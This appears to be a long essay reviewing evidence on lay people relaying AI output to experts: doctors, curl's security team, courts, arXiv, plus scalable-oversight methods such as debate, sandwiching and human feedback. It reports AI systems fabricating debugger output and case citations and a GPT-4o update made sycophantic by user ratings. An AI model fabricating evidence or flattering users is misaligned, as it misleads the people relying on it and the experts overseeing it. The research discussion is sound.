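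Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic*, reasoning, found no such harm. They gave medical interns six referral letters. Two mentioned only the main complaint, two suggested the correct diagnosis and two suggested a plausible wrong one. The results for accuracy cover 39 interns, and those for the number of diagnoses considered cover 33 or 34 of them:

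| Suggestion in the letter | Accuracy score (0 to 1) | Diagnoses considered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Correct | 0.57 | 1.52 |
| Wrong | 0.51 | 1.42 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and the suggestions did not significantly affect the interns' confidence or speed. But the suggestions did reduce the number of diagnoses the interns considered, whether or not they were correct. A shorter list can do harm only if the first diagnosis is wrong, because the doctor may then be slower to think of the alternative when the patient fails to improve.

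The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. The interns had to write a diagnosis and took about two minutes per case, while the Dutch trainees only had to say yes or no within 75 seconds. Approving a wrong answer may be easier than coming up with one. If so, a doctor who forms her own view before considering the patient's claim should be safer than one who starts by judging whether the claim is right. But 39 interns are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so the null result is weak evidence that wrong suggestions are harmless.

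*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments with experienced UK family physicians. The doctors read a short description of a patient and gave a first diagnosis. In some cases they then saw a list of other diagnoses to consider. The researchers expected the list to make doctors less certain and more willing to look further, but it had no consistent effect. In the first experiment, for instance, doctors changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it.

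The second and third experiments suggested a reason. Most of the lists included the doctor's initial diagnosis, and seeing it there may have reassured her. To test this, the researchers gave some new doctors a list without the most likely diagnosis. Among doctors whose first diagnosis was the expected one, 18.9% changed it when the list left it out, compared with 9.4% when the list included it and 18.0% when they saw no list. Doctors whose list contained their own diagnosis also rated uninformative facts about the patient as somewhat stronger support for it.

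A patient's claim could have the same effect. Suppose the woman with the lunchtime headache says it's a migraine when her doctor is already thinking of migraine. The doctor has learned nothing new, since the chatbot based its answer on the same incomplete description, but the doctor may feel more certain and not ask about onset. In all three experiments, doctors who were more certain of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it, and in the two that let doctors request more information, the more certain ones requested less.

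Earlier studies by the same research group found that a list of suggestions made doctors more accurate without significantly lengthening consultations. In those studies, doctors saw the list before they had settled on a diagnosis and could ask as many questions as they liked. In one study, actors played the patients. A patient who shows the doctor everything the chatbot suggested is offering something like these lists, but one who has cut the reply down to one diagnosis is offering something more like the referral letters, which made interns consider fewer possibilities.

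Reading about a disease can also mislead a doctor. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) summarizes five earlier experiments with 265 trainee doctors in total. In one, 19 trainees first judged the quality of a Wikipedia page about a disease, on the grounds that patients consult such pages. They then diagnosed several patients, some of whom had similar symptoms but a different disease. The trainees got 56% of these look-alike cases right, against 70% of comparable cases that did not resemble the disease they had read about. A doctor who goes through a patient's printout does much the same thing. The sample was very small, though, and a second experiment with 18 trainees, which used look-alike cases instead of a web page, found a drop of the same size.

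The other experiments changed the patient's story. Trainees diagnosed 54% of cases correctly when the story contained no misleading detail, 44% when a misleading detail came at the end and 39% when it came at the beginning. A wrong chatbot diagnosis may therefore do more harm if the patient opens with it than if she mentions it after describing her symptoms. In two further experiments, accuracy fell by about 10 points when the patient was disruptive, for example aggressive, distrustful or contemptuous. A patient who attacks her doctor with a correct AI answer could still make the doctor's reasoning worse.

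We can't take any of these figures as the effect of a patient's claim. Doctors presumably trust a colleague's letter more than a patient's chatbot, so they may accept fewer wrong claims from patients but reject more correct ones. We know less about the false rejections, because almost all of these experiments were designed to test whether doctors are too trusting.

### A hospital that gave patients a chatbot

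One large trial has tested what happens when real patients consult AI before they see a doctor. For a month in mid-2025, a public hospital in Sichuan randomly offered a chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with 117 of its doctors. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the medical records of 11,666 visits. Patients who were offered the chatbot used it before 17% of their visits.

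The chatbot tended to caution patients about drugs and encourage diagnostic tests. It added a warning 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 91% of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine, but when it mentioned tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. The chatbot usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58% of its replies. The researchers attributed the caution about drugs to developers' fear of liability. They sent the same opening messages to six well-known models and found the same pattern in all of them, though to very different degrees.

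What doctors did moved in the same direction as the advice:

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |

On average, 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a test. The second column is more reliable because it compares randomly chosen groups. The third relies on the assumption that the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it, and it applies only to patients who would take up such an offer.

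The effects were much larger among doctors who said medical knowledge from outside sources was helpful, and much smaller among those who thought patients should strictly follow their doctor's recommendations. This is good evidence that the change depended on how the doctor reacted to the patient. It also means that a doctor who is open to patients' correct claims is probably open to their wrong ones too. Doctors did not change how they treated patients who had no access to the chatbot, so they seem to have responded to individual patients rather than learned a general lesson.

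It is less clear whether the decisions got better. Antibiotics and traditional medicine are widely overprescribed in China, and prescriptions for traditional medicine fell mostly among the doctors who had prescribed the most of it before the trial. Patients who got the offer were also slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though this result was only marginally significant. This pattern suggests that patients corrected their doctors, but nobody checked which of the missing prescriptions the patients had needed or which of the extra tests found anything. Total spending did not change significantly. In signal detection terms, the doctors' threshold rose for drugs and fell for tests, but the trial can't show whether their sensitivity changed.

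Chen and colleagues also did not record the consultations, so it is unknown what the patients said. Some may have repeated the chatbot's advice, while others may have asked for a test, turned down a drug or described their symptoms better. In a survey after the visits, 80.6% of those who had used the chatbot said they had told their doctor about it. That is a far higher share than in the Polish survey, but only 13% of patients answered the Chinese one, and patients may find it easier to admit to using a chatbot when the hospital itself has sent the link.

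### The experiment nobody has published

No published trial appears to have had patients relay AI claims to doctors, with right and wrong claims assigned at random. The studies above each have part of this design. Kravitz and colleagues sent actors to real consultations to portray patients with known diagnoses, but the actors asked for drugs and did not mention AI. Van den Berge and colleagues tested right and wrong claims, but without patients. Chen and colleagues included patients and AI, but did not control what the AI told each patient or establish whether it was right. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, tested right and wrong AI recommendations, but the participants, mostly nurses, read the recommendations themselves.

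One registered trial comes close to testing this question. Burtch and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis*, planned to recruit between 288 and 960 physicians who give consultations online. Each physician receives an opening message from a simulated patient, and an AI model plays the patient for the rest of the conversation. A third of the physicians hear that an AI suggested a diagnosis, another third hear that a friend of a friend suggested one, and the rest hear no suggestion. The researchers compare each physician's diagnosis and advice with the correct answer and measure how long the physician takes to respond.

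The trial was due to finish in February 2026, and no results seem to be available yet. The friend-of-a-friend condition is clever because it can separate the effect of hearing a diagnosis from the effect of hearing that it came from AI. It is unclear from the public registration whether the suggested diagnoses are right, wrong or a mixture. If they are all wrong, the trial can measure how often doctors accept a wrong claim from a patient, but not how often they reject a correct one.

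## Does the same thing happen outside medicine?

Software maintainers, judges and research archives also receive AI claims from people who may not understand what they are sending. Much of what happens in medicine happens here too, including senders hiding that they used AI and experts receiving more claims than they can handle. But the sender's lack of expertise matters less when the expert can check the claim by machine.

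The fullest record comes from curl, a data transfer program with about 30 billion installations. Anyone can send its maintainers a security report, and they decide whether it describes a *vulnerability*, a flaw an attacker could use. The maintainers have counted the reports they receive and how many were right, which no clinic in the patient studies did.

### The curl record

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, describes how curl paid for confirmed vulnerabilities from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. The scheme paid out over $100,000 for 87 of them. The share of reports that the maintainers confirmed fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered:

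| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 in five and a half years | 15.4% |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| April and May 2026 | More than one a day | 15% to 16% |

The 2025 figures come from Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), and the 2026 ones from his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

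In May 2025, Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet received one valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). But by July, obvious AI "slop" made up only about 20% of that year's submissions. Excluding it, the confirmed share would have been about 6%, still far below the old level. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of it better. He also thought earlier reporters might already have found most of the easy flaws.

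Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each. Even at the low end, that is an hour and a half of work per report. When only 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities, the team therefore spent 30 hours for each real one, compared with about ten at the old rate. Stenberg estimated these times rather than measuring them, but some of his colleagues may have had only three hours a week for curl.

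*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one report that took Stenberg far too long to dismiss. In May 2025 someone claimed to have found a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. The debugger output was fake, and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl.

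Like some of the patients in the Polish survey, the senders also hid their AI use. After curl added a question about it to its form, they answered honestly for only three or four reports. Follow-up questions helped little because senders passed them to the model and sent back its apologies. One of Stenberg's slides reads "The human involved is just a copy-and-paste proxy". Unlike a patient, who can at least tell her doctor when the headache began, a sender who does not understand the flaw has nothing to add.

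### Better reports, and more of them

Early figures suggested that curl's decision to stop paying rewards had made little difference, but the quality of reports rose quickly from March 2026. Better AI tools are probably the main reason. Ending the rewards could explain why bad reports stopped coming, but not why the total number of reports rose. It also cannot explain the same trend in other projects, which 27 maintainers described to Stenberg. His poll was informal, and curl had received more bad reports than similar projects in 2025, so the quality of its reports may have fallen and recovered unusually sharply.

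In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from the second half of 2026, Stenberg writes that slop has practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

The maintainers were nevertheless busier than before. In early 2025 they received about two reports a week that were not vulnerabilities. By May 2026 they received about six a week, because the number of reports had grown faster than their accuracy. Many of these described ordinary bugs that were worth fixing, and each confirmed vulnerability required a fix and a public advisory. Stenberg noted that the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive. The same is true for the clinician in the queueing example.

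It is unclear how many of these reporters are lay intermediaries. Stenberg (2026), in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, writes that they range from beginners to people with decades of experience, and that most are strangers who have never reported anything to curl. The record therefore shows how a project handles claims from unknown senders, but it can't be used to calculate a separate error rate for senders without expertise.

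### What a reproducer can settle

Stenberg asks reporters to include a *reproducer*, code that the team can run to see the problem happen. If it works, the team knows the problem is real, no matter who reported it. The maintainers have to run it themselves because, as the HTTP/3 report shows, a model can make up test output as easily as a function.

In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic sent curl a report of a serious flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The report came with a complete environment for reproducing the flaw, which would have been just as convincing from someone who had never heard of HTTP/2. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

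curl's own records offer a useful comparison. In January 2026, while bad security reports were overwhelming the team, proposed changes to curl's code were causing no such trouble. Contributors have to get their changes through about 200 automatic checks before a maintainer spends any time on them. People had less to gain from sending bad code, because the rewards were for vulnerabilities, so the checks may not deserve all the credit. But Stenberg puts the difference down to them, and they clearly save the team a lot of reading.

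A reproducer cannot settle whether a flaw is dangerous. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities, many with reproducers and suggested fixes. The maintainers had asked for the scan, so no lay person stood between the model and the experts. They reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
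| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 cases but wrongly classified 36 of them as vulnerabilities. The last report had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described. curl had recently raised its standard for minor vulnerabilities, so the 11% confirmed here is not directly comparable with the roughly 15% confirmed in the spring. Still, the experts had to work hard for days on claims that came straight from a model, so their time is scarce even without an intermediary.

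### Invented citations in court

People who represent themselves in court are lay intermediaries when they ask a chatbot for legal arguments and put them before a judge. Some of these arguments cite cases that do not exist. Lawyers do this too, but they have the training to check, so we can learn little from their mistakes about what happens when a lay person carries the claim.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It contained 712 decisions around the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports 1,600 in June 2026, including 1,116 from the United States. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States,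 according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor.

These totals include both lawyers' cases and those of people without lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which put the number of cases involving US lawyers at 239 in February 2026. If the United States had about 70% of the world total at the end of 2025, as it did in June, it had about 500 cases by then. Lawyers would account for fewer than half of them, and people without lawyers probably for most of the rest. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, analysed the lawyers' cases in a copy of the database downloaded on 9 October 2025. By the following Monday, Charlotin had added three cases, all involving people without lawyers.

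Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records how two courts responded to such filings. In *Vechtel v. Gershoni*, plaintiffs in Israel who had no lawyer filed a request that contained a false quotation from one case and misrepresented another. The judge commented on the request in May 2025 and denied the motion. In *NCR v KKB* that July, a court in Alberta disregarded the fabricated citations. The Alberta court's response resembles that of a doctor who sets aside a patient's own diagnosis but still examines her, because a litigant who uses an invented citation may still have a good case.

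In both entries, the AI tool is listed only as "Implied". The court or Charlotin had to infer that the litigant had used AI, much as a doctor may have to guess where a patient's diagnosis came from.

A judge or clerk can look up a case to see whether it exists, and Charlotin has built a tool that checks references automatically. Lookup works well for wholly invented cases, such as the three Charlotin lists for a self-represented litigant in *Montgomery v. AFL-CIO*, a case in Tennessee. To catch a false quotation, someone has to open the real case and search for the words. Misrepresentation is harder still to catch, because someone who knows the law has to read the case and decide whether it supports the argument.

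The litigant could do the first of these checks herself, since looking up a case takes no legal training. eDiscovery Today describes a certification that would require lawyers and people without lawyers to state either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. A lay person could honestly sign this after confirming that every case exists and still misunderstand what the cases decided.

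Charlotin's figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because the database contains only decisions in which a court noticed a problem and that Charlotin found or was told about. It omits invented citations that everyone missed and filings in which AI helped a litigant make a sound argument. Some of the growth may also come from judges having learned what to look for.

### Papers and proofs

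arXiv, a free archive where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Volunteers with advanced degrees screen the papers. They do not review them in full, but they turn away work that is unoriginal or of little scholarly interest.

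Most of the people behind this surge are probably not amateurs. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors for many of the low-quality papers (Gault, 2026). arXiv has seen more papers with little content, more studies split into several papers, and more dense, AI-written text, all of which a trained researcher can produce. The figures do not separate professionals from amateurs, or proofs from other research, so they cannot show how often amateurs submit AI-written proofs or how often those proofs are right.

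Amateurs can be right, because the correctness of a proof does not depend on who sends it. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that it is becoming more common for AI to do almost all the work on papers as good as those at major theoretical computer science conferences. A model that can produce such a paper for a professor can also produce one for an amateur. A mathematician who ignores every stranger's proof will save a lot of time but will eventually dismiss a correct one.

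Mathematics also has the strongest mechanical check of the fields considered here. People can write a proof in Lean, a programming language, and have a computer verify every step. If the sender's proof passes, the mathematician does not have to search hundreds of lines for a gap, whether or not the sender could have found one.

But Lean checks the statement as typed, which may differ from the one in the covering email. Suppose an amateur claims to have proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If the formal version accidentally leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, Lean will accept a very short proof (four is two plus two, six is three plus three, and so on) that is valid but doesn't prove the conjecture. A mathematician would notice this omission at once, but research problems often depend on long chains of definitions,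 and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. She can skip the proof, but she still has to read the statement and its definitions.

### What is left for the expert

The settings differ mainly in how much of the expert's work a machine can take over:

| Setting | Who sends the claim | Cheap mechanical check | What the expert still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | Mostly strangers, from beginners to specialists | Run the reproducer | Whether the flaw is dangerous |
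| Courts, excluding lawyers | Laypeople | Look up the citation | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Mathematics | Professionals and amateurs | Check the proof in Lean | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
| Other research papers | Mostly researchers | Look up the references | Whether the work is sound and worth publishing |
| Medicine | Patients | Usually none | Nearly everything |

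Running a reproducer or checking a Lean proof tests the claim itself, while looking up a citation tests only whether the cited case exists. Courts are therefore closer to medicine than to software. A judge can quickly reject a made-up case, but an AI argument that misreads real cases will take her as long to assess as it would have before.

Better models will probably make the easiest checks less useful. Once models stop inventing cases, every citation will pass a lookup, and finding the remaining errors will take legal knowledge. Something similar has already happened at curl, where reports about made-up functions have largely given way to reports that exaggerate the severity of real bugs.

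### Rules about who may submit

Where no mechanical check is enough, overloaded experts have started to limit how much each person can submit. From 1 October 2026, arXiv allows each submitter two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to do about AI. Submissions still rose by about 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may have spread the moderators' time more fairly, which was its stated aim, but it did not reduce their total workload. Large numbers of people can still submit one or two papers each.

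arXiv had already made it harder for newcomers to submit. Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, whereas a university email address used to be enough, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports. ICLR, a machine learning conference, allows up to 20 papers per author for 2027 but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. These rules are cheap to enforce because nobody has to read the paper. They also do the most harm to an outsider with a correct result, who may know nobody able to endorse it.

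Other rules test whether senders understand what they are sending. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. Stenberg asks reporters to open with a short paragraph written without AI. He calls it a "reality-check", because anyone who cannot explain the flaw in a few sentences has more work to do before reporting it.

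These tests should screen out many people who only copy and paste, so the expert deals with someone who can answer questions. But they test whether the sender understands the claim, which is only indirect evidence of whether it is true. An amateur with a correct Lean proof that she doesn't understand would fail. A conference could reasonably reject her, because it wants speakers who can explain their results. But if a software project rejected a working reproducer because the sender didn't understand it, users would remain exposed to the bug.

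Penalties work best when the offence is easy to prove. arXiv can suspend authors for a year for submitting unchecked AI output, but CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. A thin but accurate paper would not be penalised. curl also banned reporters, but found that they could open a new account the next day. Stenberg has so far rejected charging for each report, partly because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

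The bluntest rule came from curl, which announced in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) that it would accept no vulnerability reports from anyone between 1 July and 3 August. The maintainers went back to reviewing new features and said they felt relieved within days. Stenberg later called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while", though he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. Since late October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess them. The maintainers do not expect this to reduce the work per report, but they hope to share it among more people.

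## Which oversight methods assume that outputs reach the checker directly?

All of the main oversight methods assume that outputs reach the checker directly. This is nearly always true during training, when whoever checks an answer reads the answer itself, usually alongside the question. The assumption becomes doubtful after release, when developers also rely on doctors and other professionals to catch mistakes, because those professionals may hear only what a user passes on.

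### What each checker sees

Sandwiching is a way to test oversight methods rather than an oversight method itself, but it belongs in the comparison because its non-experts are in much the same position as a patient using a chatbot.

| Method | Dates from | Who checks | What the checker reads | Can the checker question the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 2017 | Labellers | The prompt and the model's answers | Usually not |
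| Recursive reward modelling | 2018 | People with AI assistants | The answer and the assistants' comments | Not necessarily |
| Debate | 2018 | A person or a weaker model | Arguments from two opposed models | Not in the 2026 studies below |
| Sandwiching | 2021 | Non-experts, whose results experts then grade | The whole conversation with the model | Yes |
| Model-written critiques | 2022 | A person | The answer and a list of possible flaws | Usually not |
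| Consultancy | 2023 | A person or a weaker model | One model's case for one answer | In some studies |

In training with human feedback, labellers rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to write answers that get high ratings. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) describes an early project in which workers rated summaries of Reddit posts. Human ratings are expensive, and developers also use ratings from other AI models (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

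A labeller may read every word of a wrong answer and still approve it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training an AI system on human approval leaves it with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. They are writing about AI that does safety research, but a wrong answer that persuades a labeller can presumably persuade a patient too.

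Other methods give the checker more help. With model-written critiques, a second model points out possible flaws in the answer. This has helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, though the second model sometimes invents problems. In recursive reward modelling, people supervise a model with help from an AI assistant that raises points for them to consider, and they supervise the assistant in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that either recursive reward modelling or debate will be enough for judging safety research, because neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

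In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline, to find out what the opposing model adds.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and consultancy with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October study of 507 people. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. In the basic debate experiment, judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, judges questioned a single model, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could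 easily be due to chance.

The contrast is less clear than it looks. With two statements to choose from, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the final gap of nine points could also be chance. Still, the judges who read both sides improved and those who could ask questions did not, which suggests that hearing the other side may help a lay judge more. A doctor who hears only "It's a migraine" gets one side without its arguments. The alternatives in the chatbot's reply could have served as the other side, but the patient left them out.

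In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues used AI models as judges. Each judge was given a programming problem or logic puzzle, a stronger model's answer, and the opinion of a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. The judge could not ask questions. Adding the critic improved judgments in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

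In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking after seeing a critique. It summarized the critic's disagreement instead of testing the claim, although it had everything it needed to test it. Doctors may do something similar when they approve a suggested diagnosis in a hurry.

Many of these methods are still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production, though companies may use some without disclosing it. Human feedback, by contrast, has been a standard part of training for years.

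### When non-experts beat the model

Cotra's post, which introduced sandwiching, opens with health advice. GPT-3 had absorbed a lot of medical information, and she asked how people who knew less than the model could get its best advice and recognize it as such. The sandwiching projects she then listed involved coding, specialist questions and translation. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the health example into a challenge in which non-clinicians would try to get a model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

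Their own experiment used multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could stand in for the experts. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialist subjects. The other came from QuALITY and asked about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. They chatted with an AI model however they liked, chose an answer and rated their confidence. They answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

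| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone on both the exam questions and the story questions. Compared with unaided performance, individuals gained 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the story questions. The most-quoted gain, 36 points, comes from combining four people's votes on the story questions.

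The participants worked hard for these gains. On exam questions, they averaged 11 turns of conversation and two restarts. They learned to trust the model on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, restarting in between, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. They also found it useful to ask for facts before the answer, which kept one of them from being "primed into believing false answers".

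Participants' confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, faster than their accuracy. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible. An expert who received one of these answers would have had reason to discount the confidence that came with it.

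### Why patients did worse

In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, people with a model did far worse than the model alone and no better than people without one. Part of the contrast with Bowman's study comes from different baselines. Bowman's 2022 model got about a third of the questions wrong even at its best, so a careful person had room to improve on it. The Oxford models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full details, which left almost no room for improvement. Oxford's control group could also search the web, which Bowman's participants could not do when they worked alone.

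This does not explain why the Oxford users did so much worse than their models. A more likely reason is that exam questions are much easier to pass on. Someone has already chosen the facts that matter, so a participant can give the model the whole question. For the story questions, the software automatically put the whole story into the conversation. The Oxford participants also had their case in writing, but they had to decide what to tell the model and often left out necessary information. A real patient has no written case and must first work out which sensations are symptoms.

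With multiple-choice questions, users also know that one of four answers is right, so they can test each in turn. For the stories, participants could ask the model for a quotation and look for it in the text. The Oxford users had to judge the model's suggestions without knowing whether any was right, and they had no comparable way to check.

Bowman's participants also differed from those in the Oxford study. A data-labelling company selected and trained them, five for each set of questions. The researchers then excluded the best performer on each set, because these two had scored 84% and 89% without help and so knew more than the model. That left four people per set, compared with 1,298 in the Oxford study. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions made it harder to notice cases where the model did not help.

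Unlike patients, participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This may not have mattered much, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7 points from the first half of the work to the second. But they could have learned the most useful habits during the first few questions.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters. Some evidence on the problem of describing a case comes from Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, a sandwiching study about planning websites. A user had a detailed set of requirements in mind but started with a vague request, such as wanting a platform for sharing recipes. The researchers measured how many of the requirements ended up in the model's plan:

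| Model | Coding tool, no conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

In the structured version, users chose or ranked options and could reply that they did not know or did not care. This version did best with all three models, while for two of them free conversation did worse than no conversation. This agrees with the Google study of Fitbit users, in which chatbots that interviewed people were more accurate than one that let them lead. But an AI model played most of the users in the website study, and simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford study. The website study also covers only how users describe a problem, and the Oxford users lost more right answers when they chose among the model's suggestions than when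 they described the problem.

A commenter on Cotra's post foresaw much of this, using the example of a business owner who knows roughly what he wants and asks a lawyer for a contract. The lawyer knows contracts but not the business, and the owner does not know which details the lawyer needs. The commenter expected that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would get a much better contract, and doubted that anyone had solved this problem despite centuries of practice.

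### Oversight in training and oversight in use

Someone who works on debate or human feedback could reply that patients are irrelevant to these methods, which exist to produce good training signals. The labeller or judge reads the model's words directly, without a lay person paraphrasing them first. If a patient later garbles an answer, that may be a problem for medicine, but it isn't a flaw in the training method.

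During training, outputs do reach the checker directly, and the Oxford results give no reason to think that a debate judge will receive a distorted transcript. But a labeller who sees the model's answer directly still sees the user's problem only through the prompt. If she reads the message about a "terrible headache since lunch", she has the same incomplete facts as the model and may well rate "probably migraine" as a good answer. A labeller with medical training could instead reward the model for asking how the headache began. Model training can therefore reduce the information lost between user and model, but only if labellers know to look for missing facts.

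Oversight also continues after training. In their own documents, developers assign part of this later checking to people outside the company, in four ways.

**Advice to see a professional.** The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists several ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, including expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that teenagers should be encouraged to seek trusted offline support when a conversation becomes riskier. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, OpenAI's head of health AI says that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice".

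Sending people to a professional is sensible, and a doctor who examines the patient may catch a mistake without hearing about the chatbot. But the user decides whether to go and what to repeat to the doctor. In the US survey of young people, few of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told a trusted adult. Users can also easily leave out the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty when they repeat what it said.

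**User ratings as training data.** User ratings are the clearest case in which lay people's judgment affects training itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused this, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

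Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it, and began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. The company had given users' approval more weight than specialists' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers were experts in model behaviour, not medicine, so the episode does not show that doctors would have caught the problem.

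OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so these ratings are useful. But ratings of medical advice can come too early. The woman with the headache can rate the chatbot's answer as soon as she reads it, hours before a doctor tells her whether it was right. Until then, she can judge only whether it was clear, kind and plausible.

**Reports of faults.** Anthropic's *Usage Policy* asks people who believe that an output is inaccurate, biased or harmful to email the company or press the thumbs-down button. A programmer whose code fails to run can do this at once. A patient often can't tell that a medical answer is wrong, and the doctor who can tell usually has no access to the conversation. She could email the company, but unless the patient shows her the transcript, she can't report exactly what the patient asked or what the model wrote.

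For high-risk uses, including diagnosis and legal advice, the policy also requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation, with authority to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it. Anthropic's help page for businesses, *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, describes partners as "a second line of defense" because the company's own safety features can fail.

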